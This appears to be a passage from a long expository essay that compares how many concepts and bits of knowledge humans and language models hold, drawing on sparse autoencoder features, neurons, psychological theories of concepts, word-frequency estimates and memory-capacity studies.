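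Neel Nanda thinks this standard is too loose. According to the International Business Times, he said that several of Cammarata's examples still looked polysemantic to him. An image-model neuron that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars illustrates the disagreement. Cammarata thinks it detects pointed shapes, which would give it one function. Someone who wants units that match ordinary concepts such as "cat" and "car" would still say it has two.

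The figures for different models are also hard to compare. The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model in which he had interpreted only 1.7% of neurons in 2023. The newsletter thezvi pointed out that going from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like improvement.

Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model by having a judge model use them to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage. The predictions were 95% accurate, but the test used random text for comparison. Gao and colleagues' label for "stop" scored high on the same kind of test, so the figure may be too high. A better test replaced a neuron's actual activity with activity simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage that removing the neuron had caused. The descriptions capture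 a lot of what neurons do, but this doesn't show that each description is a single concept.

Changing the size of a network also changes what its neurons represent. Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. In small versions one neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. This resembles feature splitting without an SAE, except that the number of neurons, unlike the size of an SAE's dictionary, affects what the model itself can do.

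Neurons and concepts don't always match one to one. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" to the model's output both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. The neuron is one unit if we count names and two if we count the things named. Shone and Dunlap also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so one piece of knowledge can involve many units.

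### When one concept is a curve

SAE features and neurons are both directions, but some concepts may not have a direction of their own. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined activations from Llama 3.1 8B for days, ages, temperatures and colours. They found smooth curves and surfaces, called manifolds. The days of the week, for example, were arranged in a loop. Moving an activation from Wednesday's position towards Thursday's gradually changed the model's predictions, so the model seems to use this arrangement.

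An SAE can represent such a loop in two ways. It can use a few entries whose directions together span the whole loop, with each day corresponding to a different mixture of their strengths. Or it can "tile" the loop with many entries that each cover a short stretch, as in Michaud and colleagues' example of a circle. Bhalla and colleagues found that actual SAEs mix the two, with redundant entries for some stretches.

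"Day of the week" could therefore count as one loop, seven days, three SAE entries (the fewest that can cover a plane when strengths can't be negative), or dozens of short stretches. A 2024 post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, argued that most research could adapt to multidimensional features with little change. That may be true for explaining how models work, but not for counting features, because the highest of these counts is at least ten times the lowest.

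Curves would also help explain why training runs produce different features. A loop can be divided into stretches in many equally good ways, so SAEs that start from different weights will divide it in different places. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable features occupy the same region in every run.

It might be possible to count the curves themselves. Bhalla and colleagues grouped SAE entries according to whether they tend to activate on the same inputs or on different ones. On artificial data, the groups matched the manifolds they had built into it. They consider this approach unreliable on real models, because many entries respond to a mixture of things, but they know of no better one. They also don't claim that models consist entirely of manifolds. The concept of the Golden Gate Bridge has no obvious neighbours to form a curve with, and Michaud and colleagues' evidence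 from Gemma 2 suggests that curves don't take up most of a dictionary.

The choice of unit makes a large difference even within one layer of one model. These are the counts for a single layer of Llama 3 8B:

| Unit | Number in one layer | What sets the number |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 14,336 | The model's design |
| Neuron poles | 28,672 | The design, counting positive and negative activity separately |
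| SAE entries (Paulo and Belrose) | 131,072 | The researchers' choice |
| SAE entries shared with a second run (Paulo and Belrose) | About 39,000 | The model, the SAE's training and the threshold for a match |
| Curved regions | Unknown | How finely one separates one curve from another |

Anthropic may not be the group that settles this question. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to decompose models completely into understandable components. The reasons given are mostly about urgent safety work, such as investigating misbehaviour by deployed models, so the change isn't evidence that the components don't exist.

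### Concepts as symbols

Philosophers and psychologists debated the units of human thought long before SAEs existed. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the clearest case for definite units in *The Language of Thought* (1975), where he proposed that people think in mental symbols that combine by rules, much as words do in sentences.

Fodor's main evidence was that people who can think one thought can also think related ones. He and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is easy to explain if both thoughts contain the same three symbols in a different order. Combining symbols also explains how a person with a limited memory can understand an unlimited number of new thoughts.

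In *Concepts: Where Cognitive Science Went Wrong* (1998), Fodor argued that most concepts expressed by single words have no parts, so the concept of a dog isn't assembled from "animal", "barks" and "four legs". In his view, a symbol means dog because of a reliable causal connection between the symbol and dogs, whatever the person believes about them.

This view implies a fixed number of simple concepts. They can be combined in unlimited ways, so only the simple concepts are worth counting. The 11,100 word families in Brysbaert and colleagues' data would then be a better guide to their number than the 42,000 lemmas.

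This view makes it hard to explain how people learn concepts. Fodor thought that learning a concept would mean forming and testing a hypothesis about it, such as "this word applies to dogs". But a person needs the concept of a dog to form that hypothesis, so they can't learn the concept this way. He concluded that simple concepts are in some sense innate, even ones like "carburettor", and that experience only triggers them. Mollica and Piantadosi's lower bound for the information in word meanings rests on a similar assumption. Most psychologists find Fodor's conclusion hard to believe, but it could be false without affecting the argument that thoughts are made of reusable parts.

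### Typical examples and remembered ones

Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s raised a different problem for definite units. People agree that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is, and they confirm faster that a robin is a bird. We would expect neither result if a concept were a definition that every bird meets equally well. Prototype theory explains both by proposing that a concept is a summary of what its members are typically like, and that something belongs to the category if it is similar enough to that summary.

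If a mind stores concepts as prototypes, it has units to count, but their number depends on how finely one divides the categories. Armchairs and kitchen chairs both resemble the typical chair, and each also has a typical form of its own. One principled choice is to count categories at Rosch and colleagues' basic level. But experts often use narrower categories as readily as other people use basic ones, so the right level may be narrower for a birdwatcher than for someone else.

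Fodor objected that prototypes don't combine as concepts do. A goldfish is a typical pet fish, but it is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish. In 1983, Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rated 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, though they knew that both are odd. Typicality ratings therefore don't prove that a concept is a prototype, and may only show which examples come to mind easily.

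Exemplar theory does without the summary. In 1978, Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed that people remember individual examples and compare new things with them. In a later version by Robert Nosofsky, the probability that someone will call an animal x a dog and not a cat is

P(dog) = S_dog ÷ (S_dog + S_cat)

where S_dog is the sum of e^(−c × distance) over all the dogs the person remembers, and S_cat is the same sum for cats. Distance measures how different x is from the remembered animal, and c controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Suppose c is 1, the animal is at distance 1 from two remembered dogs, and it is at distances 2 and 3 from two remembered cats. Then S_dog is 0.74 and S_cat is 0.19, so the probability of "dog" is about 80%.

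This calculation uses no dog unit. The person has stored two animals with the label "dog", and someone who has met 300 dogs may have stored hundreds. We could in principle count the memories, but we couldn't infer from that count how many concepts the person has. The person can also regroup the same memories, for instance into animals that are safe around children, without storing anything new.

### Categories made up on the spot

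In *Ad Hoc Categories* (1983), the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou studied groupings that people invent for a purpose, such as things to sell at a garage sale or things to save from a burning house. Few people have such a category ready in memory, yet his participants could say which members were better examples, as they could for birds or furniture. The main difference was that ad hoc categories had weaker links to their members in memory.

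People can evidently produce something that works like a concept whenever they need one. If these improvised concepts count, the number of concepts has no limit, because people can always sort things by another purpose. One could count only the categories that people keep in memory, but Barsalou came to doubt that ordinary categories were so different from improvised ones.

In later experiments, Barsalou and his colleagues asked people to describe familiar categories on two occasions. Only about two-thirds of the properties a person gave on one occasion came up again on the other, and two people's descriptions had less than half their properties in common. He concluded that a concept is temporary, and that a person assembles it to suit the situation from a large and more stable body of knowledge. Daniel Casasanto and Gary Lupyan went further in a 2015 chapter titled *All Concepts Are Ad Hoc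 Concepts*.

The experiments don't require that conclusion. If a person knows 20 things about birds and lists ten at random on two occasions, the lists will share only five on average, even though the person's memory hasn't changed. So an overlap of two-thirds is compatible with a stable concept. Someone who believes that models have definite features could make the same argument about Paulo and Belrose's results, since each SAE may have found a different part of a larger set.

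Repeated questioning could help tell the two explanations apart. It should eventually stop producing new properties if people draw on a fixed store, but keep producing them as the situation changes if people construct something new each time. The same test applies to SAEs. Across nine runs, Paulo and Belrose found that the share of features unique to one dictionary fell more and more slowly and seemed to approach a level well above zero. This is evidence against a fixed set only slightly larger than one dictionary, but the set could still be much larger.

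### Is "concept" one kind of thing?

The theories so far disagree about what a concept is, but they all assume that one answer covers every case. The philosopher Edouard Machery rejects this assumption in *Doing without Concepts* (2009). He argues that a person typically has several bodies of knowledge about dogs, including a prototype, a set of remembered examples and a theory of what makes something a dog. According to Machery, the mind uses these in different tasks, and they have so little in common that psychologists should stop using "concept" as a scientific term.

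Each theory of concepts explains some experiments well. J. David Smith and John Paul Minda found in 1998 that prototypes better explained people's choices early in learning a category, while remembered examples often explained them better later on. Neither theory explains a result Lance Rips published in 1989. He asked people to imagine a round object whose size was halfway between a quarter and a pizza. They judged it more similar to a quarter but more likely to be a pizza, presumably because they knew that coins come in fixed sizes. Similarity alone would have led them to choose the quarter.

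If Machery is right, a person could have three units for dogs where a vocabulary test counts one word. For 42,000 lemmas, this would give up to 126,000 units. But that total would combine summaries, memories and theories, which are different kinds of things, so it would make more sense to count each kind separately.

Some philosophers accept his evidence but reject his conclusion. Daniel Weiskopf argues that concepts can take several forms and still belong to one kind, because they play the same role in thought. Others hold that the prototype, the examples and the theory are parts of a single concept. When someone learns that a dog they remember was really a wolf, they can correct all three, which suggests that they are connected. On this view, dogs count as one concept again, but it is still hard to decide whether two connected bodies of knowledge are one concept or two.

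### A fixed number, a relative number or none

The theories give different answers about whether a person's concepts have a total:

| View of concepts | What "dog" contributes | Is there a total? |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols (Fodor) | One simple symbol | Yes, a fixed number of simple concepts |
| Prototypes | One summary, plus others for breeds if one counts them | Only at a chosen level of detail |
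| Remembered examples | One memory for each dog remembered | Yes for memories, but only a relative number for categories |
| Temporary constructions (Barsalou) | Whatever the situation requires | No |
| Several kinds (Machery) | Up to three units of different kinds | Not for concepts in general, though perhaps for each kind |

Similar views exist about models. If features are atomic in Peng and colleagues' sense, their number is fixed, as it is for Fodor's symbols. Curved regions are more like prototypes, since nearby positions have similar meanings and the number of positions depends on where one draws the boundaries. Cammarata's neurons can be counted exactly, but the number of concepts they represent depends on what counts as one function.

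In both cases, the evidence best fits a relative number. A purely arbitrary division wouldn't explain why half the features in one GPT-2 dictionary return in almost every run, or why people agree so well that a robin is a bird. But a fixed number would require a rule for deciding whether armchairs are a separate concept from chairs, or whether "diy" is a separate feature from "do it yourself", and neither field has an accepted rule. The count is often clear for a particular level of detail. Both a person and Llama 3.1 8B can distinguish seven days of the week, and both can also be said to have a single concept of the week as a cycle.

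## How large is the gap when both counts follow the same rules?

The number of concepts in a mind or a model depends on the level of detail used to count them, so a fair comparison has to use the same level for both. The ratio of 800 features per lemma is not a fair comparison because it counts every feature in Anthropic's largest dictionary, including dead features and those for other languages, but only English lemmas. The two counts differ in at least eight ways, and most of these differences make the ratio too high.

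| Mismatch | Why it matters | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Dead features | About 22 million of the 34 million entries never activated in the test sample | Too high |
| Names | Features cover people and places, which the lemma count leaves out | Too high |
| One word in many contexts | A single lemma can have dozens of features | Too high |
| Combinations | Some entries merge several concepts, while some concepts have no entry because the model expresses them through several features | Either way |
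| Other languages and code | The lemma count covers only English | Too high |
| Grammar and position in a text | People know these things too, but a vocabulary test doesn't count them | Too high |
| One layer | Other layers may have features of their own | Too low |
| Concepts without words | People have them, but the lemma count can't include them | Too high |

Only the first of these mismatches has a known size, and correcting for it lowers the ratio to 286. A rough correction for names lowers it further, to 167, if a 20-year-old knows 30,000 names in addition to 42,000 lemmas. The effect of most other mismatches depends on what kinds of features a dictionary contains.

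### What fills a large dictionary

Templeton and colleagues looked up the features most active on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". The top five were features for that bridge, the word "bridge" in several languages, words in phrases involving "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of specific bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Most people would see three concepts here: the Golden Gate Bridge, bridges and landmarks. The other two features have more to do with wording.

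Common words can have many more features. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts, whereas a vocabulary test counts "the" once. In a smaller dictionary, a feature for "the" in mathematical writing made words like "denominator" more likely to come next. People who read mathematics presumably also expect different nouns after "the" in mathematical writing than in a recipe, so they may have something similar, but nobody has counted it.

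One use of a word can also activate several features. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a passage in which four features were active on "growing". The top two captured the "-ing" form of "grow".

Other features have no counterpart in a vocabulary test. Claude 3 Sonnet has features for particular positions in a list, whatever the list contains. Bricken and colleagues' small model had three features for base64. One responded mostly to letters, one mostly to digits, and one to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The model also had a series of features that seemed to encode a memorized stock phrase from software licences.

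Many of Claude 3 Sonnet's features respond to the same concept in several languages, so other languages add fewer features than one might expect. But some features are specific to one language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes one that responds mostly to Bulgarian prefixes, suffixes and endings. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also reports language-specific features in Google's Gemma 2 2B.

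Code and mathematics can account for a much larger share of the features. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which of about 16,000 features were active together in stretches of 256 tokens. An algorithm then sorted the features into two groups of roughly equal size, one active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. The researchers chose the number of groups, and their documents came from the Pile, which Bricken and colleagues found to be heavy in scientific writing. The share of features for code and mathematics could be quite different with other documents.

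In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 random features from a standard SAE with 65,536 entries for Qwen3.5-9B and found that only 17.2% passed a test for expressing a meaning. A judge who didn't know which type of SAE a feature came from saw ten passages that strongly activated it. The feature passed if at least six passages shared a stable meaning or function that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, could explain.

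This is a strict test, since a feature for one person could fail if the person's name alone explains when it activates. The result also depends on how researchers train the SAE. When Wang and colleagues trained an SAE of the same size on averages over stretches of text instead of single tokens, 34.8% of its features passed.

Features for single words seem to be rare. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched 3.9 million features from Neuronpedia, an online feature browser, for those that respond to one complete word and its variants, such as "climb", "climbed" and "climber". They found 364 in GPT-2 Small, 331 of them in its first layer.

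Cho and colleagues give this as 1.48%, but they divide the total for all 12 layers by the number of features in one layer. That total is 0.12% of all 294,912 features. Their loosest criteria, which also allow fragments of words, raise the number to 7,171, or 2.4% of all features. Even these criteria may miss features for concepts that have a one-word name. Claude 3 Sonnet's country features, for example, often respond to a description of the country as well as to its name.

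### An illustration with English words

The frequency threshold offers another way to estimate how many features single words could account for. The calculation below is only an illustration, because it combines a threshold from one model with word frequencies from a different collection of text.

For Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary, the threshold was about once in 12 million tokens. To find out how many English words are at least that common, we can use the law behind Brysbaert and colleagues' estimates of vocabulary growth. Gerlach and Altmann (2012), in *Stochastic model for the vocabulary growth in natural languages*, fitted it to Google's digitized books. The frequency f of the word with rank r is

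f(r) = 0.0922 ÷ r, for ranks up to 7,873

f(r) = 0.0922 × 7,873^0.77 ÷ r^1.77, for higher ranks

The word at rank 7,873 occurs about once in 85,000 words, and beyond it frequencies fall faster. A word that occurs once in 12 million words must be in this second range. Since 7,873^0.77 is about 1,000, its rank is given by

r^1.77 = 0.0922 × 1,000 × 12,000,000 ≈ 1.1 billion

r ≈ 130,000

About 130,000 English word forms, including inflected forms and one-word names, are therefore common enough to have their own feature. If each had one, those features would make up about 1% of the 12 million live features.

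The same calculation for other dictionaries shows that this share falls as the dictionary grows. The last row is an extrapolation.

| Live features | English word forms above the threshold | Share of live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 32,000 | 3% |
| 2.7 million | 55,000 | 2% |
| 12 million | 130,000 | 1% |
| 1 billion | 1.6 million | 0.2% |

A dictionary with ten times as many live features covers only 3.7 times as many word forms. If the threshold rule holds, most of the features a larger dictionary adds must represent something other than single English words.

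Brysbaert and colleagues suggest multiplying lemmas by 1.7 to estimate how many word forms a person understands, which gives 71,400 for a 20-year-old. The dictionary's count of English word forms, 130,000, is less than twice that. Even this gap may be too large, because the 130,000 include names, foreign words and misspellings, which the 71,400 exclude.

Under the same law, if people learned word forms strictly in order of frequency, the rarest of the 71,400 that a 20-year-old knows would occur about once in 4 million words. That threshold would be only about three times as high as the one for Anthropic's largest dictionary.

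### How often a person meets a rare word

People could learn even a word at the threshold of one occurrence in 12 million words, because they would hear or say it about 20 times by age 20. Brysbaert and colleagues started from a 2007 study in which students wore recorders and spoke about 16,000 words a day. If people hear as many words as they say, they hear and speak a total of 11.7 million words a year, or 234 million by age 20.

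They made similar estimates for someone who watches television constantly and for someone who reads 300 words a minute for 16 hours a day. Dividing each total by 12 million gives the number of times that person would meet a word at the threshold:

| Source of language | Words by age 20 | Meetings by age 20 | Meetings by age 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 234 million | 20 | 58 |
| Constant television | 545 million | 45 | 137 |
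| Constant reading | 2.1 billion | 175 | 525 |

The totals are too high because they assume full exposure from birth, and the reading total assumes 16 hours of reading a day. The conversation estimate may also be too high because men spoke only 11,950 words a day on average in a larger study of 2,197 participants, *Are Women Really Not More Talkative Than Men?* (2025). At that rate, a man would meet a word at the threshold about 15 times by age 20.

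Brysbaert and colleagues also estimate that someone who gets all their language from conversation has encountered 84,000 distinct word forms by age 20. This estimate includes only forms that the person would meet at least 41 times. Their formula keeps this cutoff from Gerlach and Altmann, who excluded words that appeared fewer than 41 times to avoid a bias in Google's data. The estimate is therefore compatible with the calculation above, in which the same person meets each of 130,000 forms about 20 times or more.

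Twenty encounters is an average, and rare words are unevenly spread among people. A brewer may hear "zymurgy" hundreds of times while most people never hear it. Conversation is also less varied than print, so words that are rare in books may be even rarer in speech.

Not everyone who encounters a word remembers it. *Mining a Crowdsourced Dictionary to Understand Consistency and Preference in Word Meanings* reports that 99% of people in a large online study recognized "bleak" as a word, but only 21% recognized "aardwolf". People can learn words near the threshold, but each person learns a different selection of them.

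### Where the illustration could be wrong

The threshold is measured in tokens, but Gerlach and Altmann's law uses words, and many words take more than one token. If 12 million tokens contain about 9 million words, the number of word forms above the threshold falls from 130,000 to about 110,000. If only half of those 9 million words are English, it falls to about 74,000, or 0.6% of the live features.

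Other corrections raise the number. The measured threshold was slightly lower than one in 12 million. If it were as low as one in 24 million, about 190,000 word forms would qualify, equal to 1.6% of the number of live features. The choice of text matters less. Gerlach and Altmann's fit to English Wikipedia, which has slightly different constants, gives about 148,000 word forms.

Leaving out multiword names and phrases is a larger problem. "Golden Gate Bridge" has a feature of its own, but the calculation includes only "golden", "gate" and "bridge". Nobody has counted how many such expressions are common enough to qualify. Even if there were ten times as many of these expressions as single words, the two together would account for only about 12% of the live features.

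The threshold comes from one layer of one model, and Templeton and colleagues measured it only for names of things, choosing names with few other meanings. Verbs, abstract nouns and ambiguous words may behave differently. If every word form needed ten features to cover its meanings and uses, single words would account for about 11% of the live features instead of 1%. But those extra features would be for the same words, so they wouldn't be evidence of a larger vocabulary.

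### Definitions and range of reading

Part of the gap comes from definitions and part from the range of text models learn from. We can roughly separate the two if we assume the shares found by Wang and colleagues and by Li and colleagues also apply to Claude 3 Sonnet.

| Source of the gap | Factor | Type of difference |
|---|---|---|
| Dead features | 2.8 | Definition |
| Features that fail Wang and colleagues' test of meaning | 5.8 | Definition |
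| Features for code and mathematics | 2 | Range of text |
| Rarer English words | Up to 1.8 | Range of text |
| Everything else | About 14 | Both |

These factors multiply to the original 800. Definitions account for a factor of at least 16, and we can attribute a factor of up to about 4 to the range of text. The estimate is very rough because it uses shares from two other models and assumes that code features pass the test of meaning as often as other features. Using the 34.8% that Wang and colleagues got from a different kind of SAE would lower the factor for that test from 5.8 to 2.9 and double the unexplained factor.

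The difference in reading is much larger than these factors suggest. Even Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model was trained on 100 billion tokens, almost 50 times as many as the 2.1 billion words of the constant reader. But the model's main advantage is the variety of its training text. A person who spends 20 years hearing English has little time left for Bulgarian, immunology and Haskell programming, although many people know one of them well. Most of the model's specialist features probably match concepts that some person could learn, but no one person could learn them all.

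The remaining factor of 14 also includes finer distinctions, such as the eleven features for San Francisco, and whether to count these separately is a matter of definition. It also includes concepts that people have but vocabulary tests can't count. For example, one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds when someone needs or wants to be alone. Nearly every adult has this concept, but English has no common single word for it, so it raises only the model's count.

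## Do people and models compare better in bits of stored knowledge?

Counting bits avoids one problem with counting concepts, because the total doesn't depend on how we divide knowledge into units. Suppose someone learns that Anya was born on 2 October 1996 in Princeton. If there are 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 possible cities, all equally likely, the date takes 16.04 bits and the city 7.64, for a total of 23.68. Treating the date and city as a single fact with 13.44 million possible values gives the same total.

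Measuring knowledge in bits also requires choices, and the most important is which answers count as possible before learning. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, gives the example of the year an institution was founded. A computer might store the year as a 32-bit number, but if the institution must date from between 1500 and 2025, identifying one of the roughly 500 possible years takes only about 9 bits. Someone who already knows it dates from the twentieth century needs fewer than 7. Researchers also have to decide which kinds of knowledge to include and what a person or model must do to demonstrate them.

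### A billion bits from memory experiments

In *How Much Do People Remember?*, Landauer (1986) estimated how much information adults must retain to perform as they do on memory tests. He used several methods, and all gave about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

One method starts with the rate at which people take in information. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes the experiments that Landauer analyzed. People read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. Minutes to days later, they took true/false or multiple-choice tests, which can detect even a vague memory. In many cases, people who had never seen the material took the same test, so Landauer could subtract what people could guess.

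For example, suppose people who haven't seen the material get 50% of true/false questions right, while those who have seen it get 75%. The second group has gained about 0.19 bits per question, because their uncertainty about each answer has fallen from 1 bit to 0.81. Landauer added up such gains, divided by the study time, and found a rate close to 2 bits per second for every kind of material.

At 2 bits per second for 16 hours a day, a person would take in about 42 million bits a year. That comes to 840 million by age 20 and 2.9 billion by age 70, if they forget nothing after the test. Landauer therefore also used measured rates of loss from long-term memory. A simple way to combine the two is to assume that a person loses a fixed share k of their memories each year while taking in r bits. After t years, they hold

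S = (r ÷ k) × (1 − e^(−kt))

A 70-year-old would hold 1.6 billion bits if the loss rate k were 2%, and about 800 million if it were 5%. These rates are only examples, but they show why the total stays near a billion bits unless people forget very quickly.

### What a memory test requires

Another of Landauer's methods calculates how much information a person would need to score as well as they do. *Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood* explains his model for pictures, which assumes that memory gives each picture a random code b bits long and that errors occur when two pictures have the same code.

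In a simple version, someone has seen n pictures and must choose between one of them and a new one. If the new picture's code matches none of the n stored codes, they choose correctly. Otherwise they guess. Their accuracy is then

accuracy = 1 − ½ × [1 − (1 − 2^(−b))^n]

With 1,000 pictures and 10-bit codes, they would be right 69% of the time, because there are only 1,024 codes and many new pictures would share a code with an old one. With 14-bit codes, they would be right 97% of the time. In a later experiment by Timothy Brady and colleagues, adults scored 93%, which Landauer's model converts to 13.8 bits per picture.

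Mollica and Piantadosi describe that result as a capacity of 2^13.8 unique items, or about 14,300. But this is the number of available codes, not a limit on how many pictures a person can remember. The review *Visual memory* finds no apparent limit and describes a study by Lionel Standing in which people viewed 10,000 pictures. The number of bits per picture also depends on the test. If people see twice as many pictures with equal accuracy, the model gives each picture one more bit, although people may have stored no more about it.

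According to Mollica and Piantadosi, Landauer calculated that storing the sound of a word takes 30 to 50 bits. For 42,000 lemmas, that comes to at most 2.1 million bits, or 0.2% of his estimate of a billion bits. Nearly all of that estimate must therefore be something other than the sounds of words.

### How far to trust the billion

Merkle thinks the estimate is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten. The method based on input also treats every waking second like a second in a memory experiment. Most people spend much of the day in familiar rooms doing familiar things, which would make the lifetime total too high. On the other hand, a test measures only the information needed to answer its questions. Someone who recognizes a photograph of a kitchen may also remember where the kettle was, but a test in which they only choose which of two pictures they saw doesn't measure this. Landauer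 didn't measure physical skills such as riding a bicycle either.

After another researcher criticized the estimate, Landauer (1988) replied with *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. The distinction matters for comparisons with models because a billion bits is an estimate of what an adult has retained from an ordinary life, and the same adult might be able to retain much more.

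Another objection is that human memory may not work in bits. Matuschak's *“Chunks” in human cognition* quotes the psychologist George Miller's 1956 conclusion that immediate memory can hold a roughly constant number of chunks, however many bits each contains. Chess masters have larger chunks than beginners, so they can hold more bits in mind. This finding concerns short-term memory, so it doesn't refute an estimate of the total bits in long-term memory, but it does suggest that the units matter for what people can do with their knowledge.

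In *On Counting Wisps*, Westbury (2015) recalls a 2002 conference talk in which Landauer used a different method to estimate a person's knowledge of words at 400 million bits. Westbury couldn't remember how the method worked and found the result implausibly low. The estimate covers only words, so it doesn't contradict the estimate of a billion bits for everything a person remembers.

### A language in 1.5 megabytes

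Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate is much smaller. They calculated what an English-speaking adult must have learned about how the language works, leaving out facts about the world, and arrived at 12.5 million bits:

| What the speaker learns | Best guess, in bits | Range, in bits | Basis of the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 750 | 375–1,500 | 50 sounds at 15 bits each |
| Forms of words | 400,000 | 200,000–640,000 | 40,000 words at 10 bits each |
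| Meanings of words | 12,000,000 | 553,809–40,000,000 | 40,000 words at 300 bits each |
| Frequencies of words | 80,000 | 40,000–120,000 | 40,000 words at 2 bits each |
| Syntax | 697 | 134–1,394 | Choosing the right sentence structures from the possible ones |
| Total | 12,481,447 | 794,318–40,762,894 | |

The estimate for word forms depends heavily on what the learner already knows. A word takes an average of 43 bits if the learner predicts each sound only from how common it is overall, but 16 if the learner also uses the three preceding sounds. Mollica and Piantadosi noted that the number was still falling quickly as more preceding sounds were included, and chose 10 bits per word as their estimate.

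To estimate how well people know word frequencies, researchers asked 251 participants which of two words was more common. The participants were right 76.6% of the time, which the researchers took to mean that people can sort words into about four levels of frequency, or 2 bits per word.

Meanings make up 96% of the total, so the result depends mostly on a single assumption. Mollica and Piantadosi treat each meaning as a region in a space of 300 dimensions. Someone who learns "accordion" knows it refers to a small region of that space, but may be unsure whether the region includes concertinas. The researchers used distances between words in WordNet, a database of English word meanings, to estimate how much smaller this region is than the whole space. They settled on about 1 bit per dimension.

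Their formula appears to be missing a factor of two. For the information gained when a bell-shaped distribution in N dimensions narrows from a standard deviation of R to one of r, they use N/2 × log₂(R/r), but the standard result is N × log₂(R/r). Correcting this would raise their best guess for meanings to 24 million bits, which is still within their range.

Even their upper bound of 41 million bits is only about a tenth of Landauer's 2002 estimate of 400 million for word knowledge. The two estimates may rest on different definitions of word knowledge. For example, someone who knows that accordions are common in polka bands knows something about the word that its position in a 300-dimensional space might not capture. Counting in bits evidently still requires deciding what counts as a word's meaning and what counts as knowledge of the world.

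### Why synapses give a much larger number

Estimates based on the brain's synapses, the connections between its cells, are far higher. The Salk Institute (2024) reported 24 categories of synaptic strength, with each synapse holding between 4.1 and 4.6 bits. AI Impacts' *Information storage in the brain* estimates that a human brain has 180 to 320 trillion synapses. Multiplying the two gives roughly 700 to 1,500 trillion bits, or about a million times Landauer's figure. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* reports an even higher figure, about a quadrillion bytes.

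These totals measure how many states the synapses could be in, but not how many of those states reflect something the person has learned. A synapse has some strength even before a person has learned anything. AI Impacts notes that some synapses don't appear to store information and that synapses aren't entirely independent. Synapses also process signals, so the brain may need many of them to use one piece of information in different ways.

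Computers commonly store each parameter of a language model as a 16-bit number, so a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 112 billion bits. It takes up the same amount before training, when its parameters are random and contain no learned knowledge.

Westbury's range for what the brain can store, from a billion to a quadrillion bits, therefore combines two quantities. The low end is close to Landauer's estimate of what people remember, while the high end comes from counting the brain's connections. Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts so flexibly because their brains have far more hardware than they need to store their memories.

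Mixing hardware with remembered information would also make the comparison with models meaningless. The brain has roughly 10,000 times as many bits as the 7-billion-parameter model in hardware, but the model may have more bits of stored knowledge.

### Two bits per parameter

To measure how much a model has learned, researchers need to know exactly how much information its training text contained. That is nearly impossible for ordinary text, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, made up facts about up to 20 million fictional people. They wrote these facts as English biographies and trained models on them from scratch.

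They chose nearly every detail at random, which makes it possible to calculate the information in each biography:

| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Field of study | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| City of work | Determined by the employer | 0 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

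A model needs a few more bits to remember which names belong to people in the data. It needs no extra bits for the city where a person works, because it can infer the city from the employer once it has learned where each company has its headquarters.

A model's partial knowledge of a fact also counts. If it gives the correct birth city a probability of one half, 1 bit of the original 7.64 bits of uncertainty remains, so the model has stored about 6.64 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li used a more careful version of this reasoning to calculate the least information a model must hold to perform as well as it does.

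They found that models could store about 2 bits per parameter across many model sizes, shapes and types of data. A model with 100 million parameters would hold 200 million bits, enough for nearly 4 million of these biographies. The model doesn't have to memorize sentences word for word, since it can use the same knowledge to answer questions such as when someone was born.

The result depends heavily on training. Each fact had to appear about 1,000 times, often in different wording. With 100 appearances, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. Storing a trained model's parameters as 8-bit numbers did not reduce capacity, but 4-bit numbers reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

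Irrelevant text reduced stored knowledge the most. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this marker to a reliable website's name, which a model can learn to associate with useful facts when it appears at the start of a page.

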